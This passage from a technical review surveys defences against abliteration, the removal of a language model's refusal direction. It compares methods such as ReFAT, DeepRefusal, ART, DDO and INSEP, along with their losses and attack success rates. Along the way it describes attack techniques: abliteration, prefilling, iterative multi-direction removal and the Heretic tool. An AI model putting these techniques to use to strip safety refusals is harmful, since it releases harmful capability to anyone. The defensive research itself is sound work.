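Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) arrived at this idea from research on jailbreaks in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered. For language models it takes a lot of compute, because finding one effective attack can take thousands of runs of the model, so Yu and colleagues looked for a substitute that needed less. They recorded the activations of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests before and after four kinds of prompt attack, including adversarial suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. All four shifted the activations roughly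 opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

This evidence is much broader than that of Arditi and colleagues, who studied a single suffix in Qwen 1.8B. It suggests that subtracting the refusal direction can substitute for many attacks at once. Yu and colleagues go further and argue that the subtraction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared it with 99 random changes of the same size, and the refusal directions from the last few layers were close to the most damaging. This is a weak test, because the activations have thousands of dimensions and most random directions have little to do with refusal.

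ReFAT works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute the difference between their average activations at each layer. Call the whole set of differences $R$.
2. For harmful requests, subtract $R$ from the activations $H$ with probability $p = 0.5$. The subtraction covers roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in both cases. On harmless requests, leave the activations alone and train the model to answer helpfully.

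The loss has one term for each case:

$$L = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u, H_u)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $x_u$ a harmless request and $y_u$ a helpful answer. Yu and colleagues recompute $R$ so often because the activations change as the weights do. The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless questions that sound risky.

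To test the result, they suppressed the refusal direction in the finished models. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automatic judges.

| Model | Undefended | Same training without suppression | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Adding more refusal examples alone barely helped Llama, so most of its improvement came from the suppression. MMLU scores stayed within 0.7 points of the undefended models' scores. Prompt attacks also became less effective. Adversarial suffixes, for example, succeeded 11.6% of the time against the retrained Gemma, compared with 61.4% against the original. Under attack, the retrained Llama sometimes opened its answer in a friendly tone and then refused, whereas the undefended model usually followed such an opening with harmful instructions.

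The method adds little computation to ordinary fine-tuning, using 1.5 times as many forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Two competing methods need 11 times as many of each, and a third needs 2,566 times as many forward passes and 6 times as many backward passes. Yu and colleagues report that the method uses 1,700 times fewer total passes than the third, but that ratio holds only for forward passes. Counting both kinds, the ratio is about 1,000.

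### Where ReFAT falls short

ReFAT was tested against a gentler attack than standard abliteration. Yu and colleagues set the component along the refusal direction to its average value on harmless requests, rather than to zero. They did this because that average isn't near zero in Llama 3 8B, and deleting the component had degraded the models in early trials. Their attack succeeded against 53.3% of requests on the undefended Llama 3 8B. In DeepRefusal's tests, deleting the component outright in the same model raised the success rate to 92.5%. The two groups used different requests and judges, so the attack may not account for all of the difference, but the lower starting point makes ReFAT's 10.4% less convincing.

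Some adversarial suffixes still worked against ReFAT. Several of these pushed the model into answering in Italian or heavy slang, which is very different from the plain English requests ReFAT uses to estimate its directions. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating them from more varied text. The over-refusal test favoured ReFAT because the test questions came from the same dataset as the 150 risky-sounding training examples. In Brugere and colleagues' independent comparison, five of eight models scored lower with ReFAT than with no defence.

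### DeepRefusal: suppression at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant called DeepRefusal, which differs from ReFAT in three ways: it uses one fixed direction for the whole training run, it deletes the component along that direction completely, and it does so at random places, so the model can't predict where the signal will be missing.

Before training, the developer computes candidate directions at every layer and picks the one that best controls refusal, both when added and when removed. During training, two random draws decide what happens to each activation $h$:

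$$h' = h - q\,m\,\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, so $\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$ is the part of $h$ that lies along it. The draw $q$ applies to a whole layer, and $m$ applies to one token. Each equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Suppression at any one point requires both to equal 1, which happens with probability $p^2$, or a quarter of the time at the recommended $p = 0.5$. The method makes separate draws for the outputs of the attention part, the MLP and the residual stream.

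DeepRefusal also prepares the model for prefilling. For some harmful requests the training text already contains the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must refuse from there. Written out, the loss is

$$L = 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x', y'_{<k}; h')\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x; h')\big],$$

where $x'$ is a harmful request, $y'_{<k}$ the opening of a harmful answer and $y$ the desired reply. The second term covers the remaining training pairs, including harmless requests with helpful answers. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 borderline questions meant to limit over-refusal. Training took about 45 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

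They attacked each finished model twice. In one attack they removed the direction they had computed on the original, undefended model. In the other they computed a new direction on the defended model and removed that. The table shows attack success rates, and the third column gives the result of the same training with no suppression.

| Model | Undefended | No suppression, new direction | DeepRefusal, original direction | DeepRefusal, new direction |
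|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The Llama 3 and Gemma results are the strongest that any of the four methods has produced. Llama-2 is the exception. There, removing the old direction had no effect, because the model had learned to refuse without it, but the training had evidently built a new signal that an attacker could partly find and remove. For Mistral 7B, the fourth model in the study, Xie and colleagues report only the attack with a transferred direction, which never succeeded. A jailbreak that disguises requests as programming tasks still worked on Mistral 73.5% of the time.

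How often the direction is suppressed matters a great deal. In separate runs on Llama 3 8B, Xie and colleagues varied $p$ and measured over-refusal on 200 harmless questions chosen to sound harmful.

| $p$ | Chance of suppression at one point | Attack success, new direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
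| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Almost all of the protection appears between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$. When suppression is rare, the model can probably still use the refusal signal from the layers and tokens where it survives, so training does little to make it develop another. Under constant suppression, the model refuses half of the harmless questions. A developer would have to repeat this search for each new model, since the threshold may lie elsewhere. Attack success at $p = 0.5$ is 3.3% here and 0.2% in the main results, which gives some idea of how much such figures vary between runs.

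The training had little effect on general knowledge. Llama 3 8B scored 63.6% on MMLU afterwards, compared with 63.8% before. MT-Bench scores dropped by 0.4 to 1.0 points across the four models. In three of them, the same training without suppression lowered the score at least as much, so the training data probably caused most of the drop. The 500 borderline training examples came from the same two datasets as the over-refusal test, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar questions.

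Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but it became unstable and often failed to control refusal at all. Attacks succeeded 75.8% of the time after this training, and 77.4% of the time after a version with a separate direction for each layer. ReFAT has both features, yet Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% attack success on the same model. Part of this conflict could be because one method deletes the component and the other resets it, though neither paper has evidence that settles this. A developer choosing between the two methods should test both against plain deletion of a newly computed direction.

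### ART: training on an abliterated copy

An attacker who abliterates a model changes its weights, and ART simulates exactly that. Kuo and colleagues designed it after finding that abliteration got past SEAM and, less easily, TAR. Its structure resembles TAR's, with abliteration in the place of harmful fine-tuning. At each training step the developer does the following:

1. Compute a refusal direction at every layer from differences in average activations.
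2. For each layer in turn, make a copy of the model and remove that layer's direction from the copy's weights. Keep the copy that finds harmful answers most probable. (To save time, Kuo and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer only every ten steps.)
3. Measure how probable harmful answers are in the abliterated copy, and compute the gradient there.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights, together with a second one that preserves desired behaviour. Discard the copy.

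Write $\theta$ for the original weights, $\tilde\theta$ for the abliterated copy's, and $\mathrm{CE}$ for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in fine-tuning. The two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}(\tilde\theta;\, y^-) + \varepsilon\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{ret}} = \mathrm{CE}(\theta;\, y^+),$$

where $y^-$ is a harmful answer, $y^+$ is a text the model should still produce and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The update is

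$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\tilde\theta} L_{\mathrm{ar}} + 2\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{ret}}\big).$$

The logarithm keeps the training stable by dividing the gradient of $\mathrm{CE}$ by $\mathrm{CE}$ itself, so the push to raise the loss on harmful answers weakens as those answers become less likely. Without the logarithm, the developer would be pushing that loss upwards with no limit. As a shortcut, ART applies a gradient from the altered copy directly to the original weights, as TAR does.

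Kuo and colleagues are inconsistent about what $y^+$ contains. Their general notation makes it a refusal of a harmful request, but they also say they left such examples out of ART because including them increased refusals of harmless requests. In ART, $y^+$ is therefore probably ordinary harmless text. Anyone reproducing the method would need to resolve this first.

The training itself takes little computation, with 200 steps of four examples for Gemma 3 1B and 1,000 steps for Llama 3.1 8B. Once every ten steps, it also tries out every layer, which takes more computation in deeper models. On Gemma, the researchers used ART alone and on top of the two older defences. The first three result columns show attack success on harmful requests from BeaverTails.

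| Gemma 3 1B | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20% | 93% | 96% | 0.0% |
| ART | 5% | 49% | 67% | 11.0% |
| SEAM | 16% | 80% | 76% | 3.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 2% | 64% | 68% | 9.0% |
| TAR | 4% | 76% | 66% | 13.5% |
| TAR and ART | 1% | 55% | 56% | 5.0% |

ART alone nearly halved the success rate of abliteration, but the model also refused about one in nine harmless requests. When the attacker also prefilled the answer, the success rate rose back to 67%. Adding ART to either of two older defences always improved that defence, but against abliteration alone, both combinations did worse than ART by itself.

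Kuo and colleagues say in their abstract that ART reduces the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%, but the nine reductions in their Gemma experiment run from 3 to 44 percentage points, and only four lie between 10 and 20. Relative reductions fit the claim no better. The claimed range is too low for the drop in abliteration's success when ART was applied to the undefended model, and too high for the drop in prefilling's success when ART was added to TAR.

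On Llama 3.1 8B, Kuo and colleagues also tested harmful fine-tuning, with another judge and other requests from BeaverTails.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliteration | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.0% | 76.6% |
| ART | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| TAR | 83.0% | 50.4% |
| TAR and ART | 67.0% | 43.0% |

If an attacker uses whichever method works better against each model, the success rate is 99.0% against the undefended model, 83.0% against TAR, 76.8% against ART and 67.0% against the combination. TAR and ART together give the best protection in this test, mainly because TAR defends against the attack that ART does not address, but the model still answers two thirds of the harmful requests. Kuo and colleagues give no figures for the combined model's general ability, and TAR alone lowered this model's MMLU score by more than 20 points. They present ART as a first attempt.

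ART's main loss makes harmful answers less likely without making a clear refusal more likely, so a model can satisfy it by being evasive. When Brugere and colleagues asked a model they had trained with ART how to write a controversial headline for a blog, it replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" and "strong emotions" meant. Kuo and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss a reply like that. The share of harmless questions that the model fails to answer may therefore be higher than 11%.

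### Can the attacker find another direction?

Brugere and colleagues object to training against one estimate of the refusal direction, as ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART do, because an attacker can form another. All three methods leave harmful and harmless requests far apart in the activations, so an attacker can still measure the difference between them. The objection also applies to extended refusals, which Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only against directions computed as a difference between two averages.

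The phrase "one estimate", taken literally, fits DeepRefusal best. ReFAT and ART compute new directions throughout training, so a model is exposed to many of them. But they compute each direction in the same way, as a difference in averages over similar prompts. Answers in Italian and slang got past ReFAT, which shows that a defence can fail just outside the range of its training data.

DeepRefusal provides mixed evidence on whether training against one refusal direction protects against others. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded on 0.0% of requests with the old direction but 36.9% with a new one. On Llama 3 8B, Xie and colleagues also tried directions built in three other ways. Two followed the work of Wollschläger and colleagues on perpendicular and independent refusal directions, and the third came from a boundary that separates harmful from harmless activations. Attacks using these directions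 succeeded on 46.8% to 90.6% of requests on the undefended model and at most 1.3% on the defended one, so training against one direction can sometimes protect against others. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat this test on Llama-2, where it would have been most informative.

Attacks have meanwhile become more thorough. Brugere and colleagues describe some that remove several directions at once, and one that also accounts for how activations vary around their averages. They report that the original papers on these four defences each tested only one kind of abliteration, and that none repeated the defence training with different random seeds to see whether the result held.

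The best argument for these methods is that they make abliteration harder, even if they can't prevent it, and some evidence supports this. On Gemma 3 1B, the same search bypassed refusals on 93% of requests before ART and 49% after. Abliterating a model trained to give extended refusals also damaged the model. Someone who runs a standard tool once may not get a capable, compliant model, and may give up.

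Nobody has measured how much more time, computing power or skill an attacker needs to defeat these defences. Kuo and colleagues recorded how attack success grows with the number of variants an attacker tries, but only for SEAM and TAR, not for ART. Making the attack harder also protects less than it seems to, because once one person succeeds and shares the altered model, everyone else can download it.

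## Hiding the refusal signal

An attacker who abliterates a model first estimates the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on one group of prompts from those on another. Extended refusals, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART don't interfere with this estimate, but train the model to refuse even after the direction is removed. Four other methods, all from 2026, try to make the estimate wrong, so that the attacker removes an unimportant direction and the model keeps refusing.

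AMRA moves the refusal signal into random directions. DDO adds a second, stronger signal for the attacker to find. Bait-and-Recover cancels the signal in the layer where the attacker measures it and restores it one layer later. INSEP retrains the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction the attacker would estimate.

### Refusal aliases

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, which edits a finished model's weights without further training. In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the MLP, and several others read from it. AMRA changes what the two matrices write, then adjusts the ones that read to match.

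The developer first removes the refusal direction from one layer at a time to find the layers where this weakens refusal. For each writing matrix $W$ in those layers, the developer compares its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts and finds the few directions along which they differ most. The edit is

$$\tilde W = W + (A - R)^\top R\, W,$$

where the rows of $R$ are those directions and the rows of $A$ are random vectors, the aliases. With a single direction $r$ of length 1 and a single alias $a$, an output $y$ becomes

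$$\tilde y = y - (r\cdot y)\,r + (r\cdot y)\,a.$$

Suppose $y = (3, 1, 0)$, refusal lies along $r = (1, 0, 0)$ and the alias is $a = (0, 0, 1)$. AMRA changes the output to $(0, 1, 3)$. Like abliteration, it subtracts $(r\cdot y)\,r$, but it also adds the same amount of signal along $a$.

A later layer that looked for refusal in the first coordinate now finds 0 there, so the model would stop refusing. To prevent this, the developer runs the same prompts through the original and edited models and records what each reading matrix receives. If $x_c$ is the original input and $x_p$ the altered one, the developer changes the reading matrix so that

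$$W_{\text{new}}\,x_p \approx W x_c.$$

In the example, the corrected matrix would read the third coordinate. The correction covers only the strongest directions in the input (8 for Llama-3-8B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B), so some of the disturbance stays in the model.

An attacker who measured the edited model in this example would find the third coordinate as easily as the first, so moving the signal once protects very little. AMRA edits many layers (layers 9 to 31 in Llama-3-8B), which should scatter the signal over many unrelated directions.

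Truong subtracts an average from the activations before comparing them but doesn't specify whether each group has its own average. Subtracting separate averages would cancel the difference that abliteration uses, so anyone reproducing the method needs to settle this first.

| Model | Refusal score after abliteration, undefended | Refusal score after abliteration, AMRA | GSM8K (school maths), undefended | GSM8K, AMRA |
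|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.69 | 7.85 | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −16.01 | −1.31 | 56.2% | 33.6% |

A higher refusal score means that the model keeps more of its refusal behaviour. Truong doesn't give a formula, but negative values suggest the log-odds score that Arditi and colleagues used,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the answer opens with a refusal word. On that scale, 0 is an even chance and −1.31 is about 21%, so AMRA would leave Gemma refusing some of the time instead of almost never. The Llama result would look much less impressive. A score of 5.69 corresponds to 99.7%, which means that the attack had hardly worked on the *undefended* model. Other researchers have abliterated Llama-3-8B with success rates above 85%, so the attack in this test was probably weak.

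Truong also reports how often the models gave harmful answers, but those figures seem to come from models before abliteration. They show undefended Gemma answering only 2% of harmful requests, which would be hard to reconcile with its score of −16 if the figures came from abliterated models. The evidence for AMRA therefore comes from one attack on two models, measured by a score that doesn't count harmful answers. AMRA also reduces Gemma's accuracy at school maths by two fifths, and in Brugere and colleagues' comparison it made several smaller and larger models incoherent.

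### The original weights must stay private

Truong intends AMRA for developers who have not yet released their model. Anyone who has the unprotected weights can abliterate those and ignore the protected version. The other defences in this section and the retraining methods described earlier must also be applied before release. Researchers can use Llama 3 or Gemma to test how well a defence works, but the defence can't protect those models because the original files are already on thousands of computers.

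So a developer has to apply the defence before the first download, and a leak of the undefended original would defeat it. The benefit is also limited if an older open model has similar ability, since an attacker could abliterate that one instead. The need to act before release makes quick methods more useful, and speed is one of DDO's main advantages.

### Planting a decoy

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a stronger decoy signal at right angles to it. The attacker's subtraction then mostly picks up the decoy.

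DDO builds the decoy out of units in the model's MLP layers. Each unit reads a value from the residual stream, passes it through a gate and writes the result back along a fixed direction. The developer takes over units that normally contribute very little. In the main test on Llama-3-8B, one unit per layer was enough. The developer makes each unit read the refusal direction and write along a decoy direction $u$ perpendicular to it. If the unit reads an amount $a$ of refusal signal, it writes

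$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\;u,$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ are adjustable constants and $\sigma$ is the function that turns scores into probabilities. With $s = \beta = 1$, a harmless request with $a = 1$ produces a decoy of about 0.7, and a harmful one with $a = 4$ produces about 15.7. Four times the refusal signal gives more than 20 times the decoy.

Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations differ by 4 along the refusal direction and by 40 along the decoy. The attacker's estimate then points almost entirely along the decoy, and its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is

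$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 40^2}} \approx 0.10.$$

Deleting the estimated direction removes only about 1% of a signal that lies purely along the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on this overlap. For an attacker who removes one direction,

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_1 - \rho},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the decoy in the attacker's measurements, $\rho$ the strength of everything else, and $\rho_R$ the part of $\rho$ that belongs to refusal. With the numbers above, the limit is $4/(40-4) \approx 0.11$, just above the actual value.

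But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If an attacker deletes the difference between two averages, the averages become equal at that point in the model, no matter how much of the difference was decoy. The model can still refuse if later layers add new refusal signal, or if refusal depends on more than the averages. This may be why Muhamed and colleagues found that, in models where a few layers control refusal, decoys worked better before those layers than inside them.

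### Training the decoy

Random decoy directions aren't enough, so DDO tunes them on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts while the rest of the model stays fixed. The training loss has four terms:

- A refusal term makes refusals likely on harmful prompts.
- A retention term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original's.
- A confusion term simulates abliteration on the current model and penalises any change this makes to the model's output.
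- A first-token term makes answers start with words like "Sorry" instead of "Sure". Without it, training can produce answers that agree and then change course mid-sentence.

Removing or replacing one part at a time shows how much each contributes. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B under standard abliteration, and the share of harmless but harmful-sounding questions that the model answered when it was not under attack.

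| Version | Attack success rate | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Random decoy directions | 72.3% | 99.6% |
| No confusion term | 43.2% | 82.0% |
| No first-token term | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| No retention term | 22.4% | 86.4% |
| Randomly chosen units | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Full DDO | 1.8% | 91.6% |

The full method lowered the MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8%. An optional extra edit, which removes a direction linked to over-refusal, raised the share of harmless questions the model answered to 99.2%. On five other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Yi, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GLM families, standard abliteration succeeded at most 8% of the time.

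Muhamed and colleagues report that the defence takes about two minutes on one A100 graphics processor, 30 to 450 times less than the retraining defences they compared it with. That figure covers a single configuration. The best way to insert the decoy differs between models, and they ran 15 trials for each of two ways. At two minutes a trial, that comes to about an hour, which is still little computing time.

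### Attackers who measure again

DDO does much worse against an attacker who repeats the attack. In one test, the attacker deleted the estimated direction, measured the altered model again, deleted the next direction, and so on for up to eight rounds. The attacker's most successful round worked on 65% of harmful requests in Llama-3-8B. The success rate was 58% against the best retraining defence and 60% against ReFAT, so DDO was only slightly worse than methods that take hours of training. All of these defences had kept the success rate of standard abliteration below 5%.

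The 65% and the 1.8% come from different versions of DDO. The version with the best result against standard abliteration has one decoy unit per layer, while the version in the eight-round test has eight groups of units that respond to slightly different directions. A developer can't release both. Spreading a fixed amount of decoy strength $B$ evenly over $k$ directions leaves each with

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{k}},$$

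so a strength of 40 becomes four decoys of 20. Having more decoys helps against an attacker who removes many directions, but makes the model easier to attack with one. In one experiment, going from one group to four raised the success rate of a single-direction attack from 10% to 27%.

Results for attacks that remove 16 directions at once are harder to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues report a success rate of 5% against DDO with a single group in one place and 39% in another. They may have used different models or settings, but the gap is too large for a developer to rely on the lower figure.

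They also tested Heretic, Weidmann's automated abliteration tool, which tries many edits and keeps the best. With 200 attempts, its success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 88.7% to 18.0%. With RepBend, a defence that retrains the model to reshape its activations, the rate was 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that retraining spreads refusal over many weights, which makes it harder to edit out.

An attacker who knows about DDO could also try to find the altered units and switch them off. The search described in the paper looks for units aligned with the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. The decoy had spoiled that estimate, so the altered units didn't stand out, and giving the attacker more prompts didn't steadily improve the results. A search that doesn't depend on the estimate would be a harder test of DDO.

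Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 other ways of editing a finished model. Several that rotated or redirected the refusal signal failed once the attacker measured the edited model, and attacks then succeeded 68% to 92% of the time. AMRA wasn't among the 14, but it also moves the signal by a fixed linear edit, so its results need checking against an attacker who measures repeatedly.

### Bait in one layer, repair in the next

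*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cancels much of the refusal signal where the attacker looks, rather than drowning it out as DDO does. It adds a small set of weights, the bait, to one layer and a second set, the recovery, to the next.

In an invented example, a harmful request has a refusal signal of 3 when it leaves a layer, and a harmless request has 0. The bait subtracts 2.7 from the harmful request, so an attacker who measures there sees a difference of only 0.3. The recovery weights in the next layer add back 2.7, and the model behaves almost as it would without the bait. The bait also writes a second signal for the recovery weights to use, in a random direction perpendicular to the refusal direction.

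If one loss adjusted both the bait and the recovery weights, the easiest way to repair the model would be to remove the bait. Gao and colleagues therefore train the bait only on losses that make harmful and harmless requests hard to separate and that keep the disturbance large. They train the recovery weights only on a loss that returns the activations to their original values. The developer trains these pairs in two passes, first on every second layer and then on the layers in between, so that the bait covers the whole middle and later part of the model. The developer then merges both sets of weights into the model's ordinary weights.

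They tested the method by running Heretic for 200 attempts per search. They counted only edits that kept the change in the model's behaviour on harmless prompts within a set limit, because an attacker wants to remove refusals without otherwise changing the model. They measured this change by KL divergence, where 0 means identical predictions. The table shows the lowest refusal rate among these edits, so higher figures are better for the defender.

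| Model | Undefended, KL up to 0.05 | Defended, KL up to 0.05 | Undefended, KL up to 0.10 | Defended, KL up to 0.10 | Undefended, KL up to 1.0 | Defended, KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 78% | 46% | 78% | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 67% | 11% | 60% | 8% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 17% | 84% | 5% | 67% | 2% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 82% | 3% | 82% | 0% | 59% |

At the main limit of 0.10, the average refusal rate rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. General knowledge hardly changed, although Gemma-3-1B became 3.9 points worse at following exact instructions. Despite this large improvement, the attacker still has a model that, on average, fails to refuse more than a quarter of harmful requests.

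In a few cases, the defence made refusals easier to remove. Under the strictest limit in the table, Heretic removed more refusals from the defended Qwen3-4B than from the original. When Heretic used a separate direction for each layer, the defence also lowered both Qwen models' refusal rates at the 0.10 limit, from 94% to 81% and from 99% to 88%. These attacks had barely worked on the undefended models, so an attacker would have chosen another one. But a developer who tested only such a setting would conclude that the defence did harm.

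The recovery weights can restore only what they can compute from the activations that reach them, so information about refusal must still be in the residual stream after the bait, in a form that a difference between averages doesn't capture well. A better statistic might detect it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, since they tested only Heretic's standard estimate and not, for example, medians or methods that account for how activations vary around their averages. They also didn't compare their method with other defences. Brugere and colleagues could not independently test this method or DDO because both appeared too late to include.

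### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, adds no false signal. It fine-tunes the model so that the attacker's subtraction yields very little.

Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let $p = h\cdot\hat r$ be the position of an activation $h$ along it. The separability of the two groups is the squared gap between their means divided by the sum of their variances:

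$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

If the means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, separability is $16/2 = 8$, and the groups barely overlap. If the means are 1 and 0 with the same variances, separability is $1/2 = 0.5$, and many harmless requests lie further along the direction than many harmful ones. The model can't lower separability just by shrinking its activations. Halving every activation in the first example gives means of 2 and 0 and variances of 0.25, so separability is still $4/0.5 = 8$.

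Bait-and-Recover uses a similar ratio but divides by the spread in every direction. INSEP counts only the spread along $\hat r$.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and record the activations at the last token of each.
2. Find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average relative to their spread. Choose the 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts that are most separable along it.
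3. Recompute $\hat r$ from the chosen prompts and measure separability at every layer.
4. Update a small set of added weights to reduce separability in the layer where it is highest, while keeping the model's refusals and normal answers.

Choosing the most separable prompts focuses training on whatever an attacker could still exploit. Without step 2, the model might mix typical requests together but leave one kind, such as requests about weapons, clearly separate. The axis has to be fixed before the prompts are chosen because activations have far more dimensions than a batch has prompts, so some direction will always separate the batch perfectly.

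There are about $10^{37}$ ways to choose 64 prompts from a group of 128, but the search needs to check very few of them. When the prompts are sorted along the axis, the best choice from each group is always an unbroken run, because replacing a prompt inside the run with one outside it increases the spread by more than it can increase the gap. Each group has only 65 possible runs, so the program checks all $65 \times 65 = 4{,}225$ pairs and is certain to find the best one.

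### Keeping refusals and normal answers

Lowering separability alone could produce a model that treats every request alike, either by answering everything or by refusing everything. INSEP's full loss therefore has three more terms:

$$L = \lambda_d\,\frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{R} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{P}.$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training, and the $\lambda$s weight the terms. The refusal term $\mathcal{R}$ trains the model to reproduce the refusals it gave before the defence, and $\mathcal{C}$ does the same for its answers to harmless prompts. Both leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so that training doesn't reinforce its mistakes. The prefilling term $\mathcal{P}$ trains the model to refuse even when its answer already starts with an agreement, whose wording changes at every step.

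Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B several times, leaving out a different term each time. They also replaced the search for separable prompts and layers with random selection. In the table, harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for how far the attacked model complied with harmful requests. The last column is the share of replies that addressed the question directly.

| Version | Harm after standard abliteration | Harm after Heretic | Harm after prefilling | Direct replies |
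|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 99.5% |
| Random selection | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 98.6% |
| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.008 | 98.5% |
| No prefilling term | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.062 | 98.9% |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 99.2% |
| No separability term, random selection | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 99.4% |
| No term for normal answers | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 57.7% |
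| No refusal term or term for normal answers | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 58.8% |

After standard abliteration, the undefended model's harm score was 0.801. Of the versions that still gave sensible answers, those trained without the separability term were the easiest to abliterate, which supports the idea behind the method. But their harm scores were still only about half that of the undefended model, so ordinary training on refusals and prefilled answers provides much of the protection.

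Without the term for normal answers, the model had some of the lowest harm scores in the table, but only because it had largely stopped giving useful replies. That version would look better than the full method to anyone who measured only harm.

The prefilling term helps against both abliteration and prefilling, perhaps because it teaches the model to refuse at later points in an answer. Choosing the prompts and layers carefully seems to matter less than the terms of the loss. The difference between 0.052 and 0.110 may be partly due to chance, since the full method scored 0.076 against Heretic in this experiment and 0.171 in the main results with the same settings.

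### Hiding refusal without erasing it

INSEP resembles concept erasure, a group of techniques that remove a concept from a model's activations. One of these, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier (a rule that adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold) can detect the concept. Brugere and colleagues point out that using such a technique on refusal would also remove the refusal behaviour, which is what the attacker wants.

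INSEP removes the difference along one direction while requiring the model to keep refusing, so the model must base its refusals on something that deleting this direction doesn't affect. At one middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the gap between the two means from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the spread from 0.39 to 1.33. By the formula above, separability dropped from about 15 to less than 0.01. Training also made directions estimated from different sets of prompts less alike, lowering their cosine similarity from 0.99 to about 0.8.

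A linear classifier that accounts for how activations vary together could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. An attacker could delete that classifier's direction instead, which raises harm from 0.08 to 0.40 on the undefended model. On the INSEP model, harm reached only 0.036, about the same as with ordinary abliteration. Brugere and colleagues found that this direction separates the two groups from the first layer, before the model could have processed the request much, so it probably reflects the request's topic rather than the decision to refuse.

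This result shows that deleting a direction along which harmful requests are still detectable doesn't necessarily stop a model from refusing them. It answers the objection to INSEP that the signal must be somewhere, because a model has to recognise harmful requests in order to refuse them. The test covers only one small model and one alternative direction.

### What INSEP leaves open

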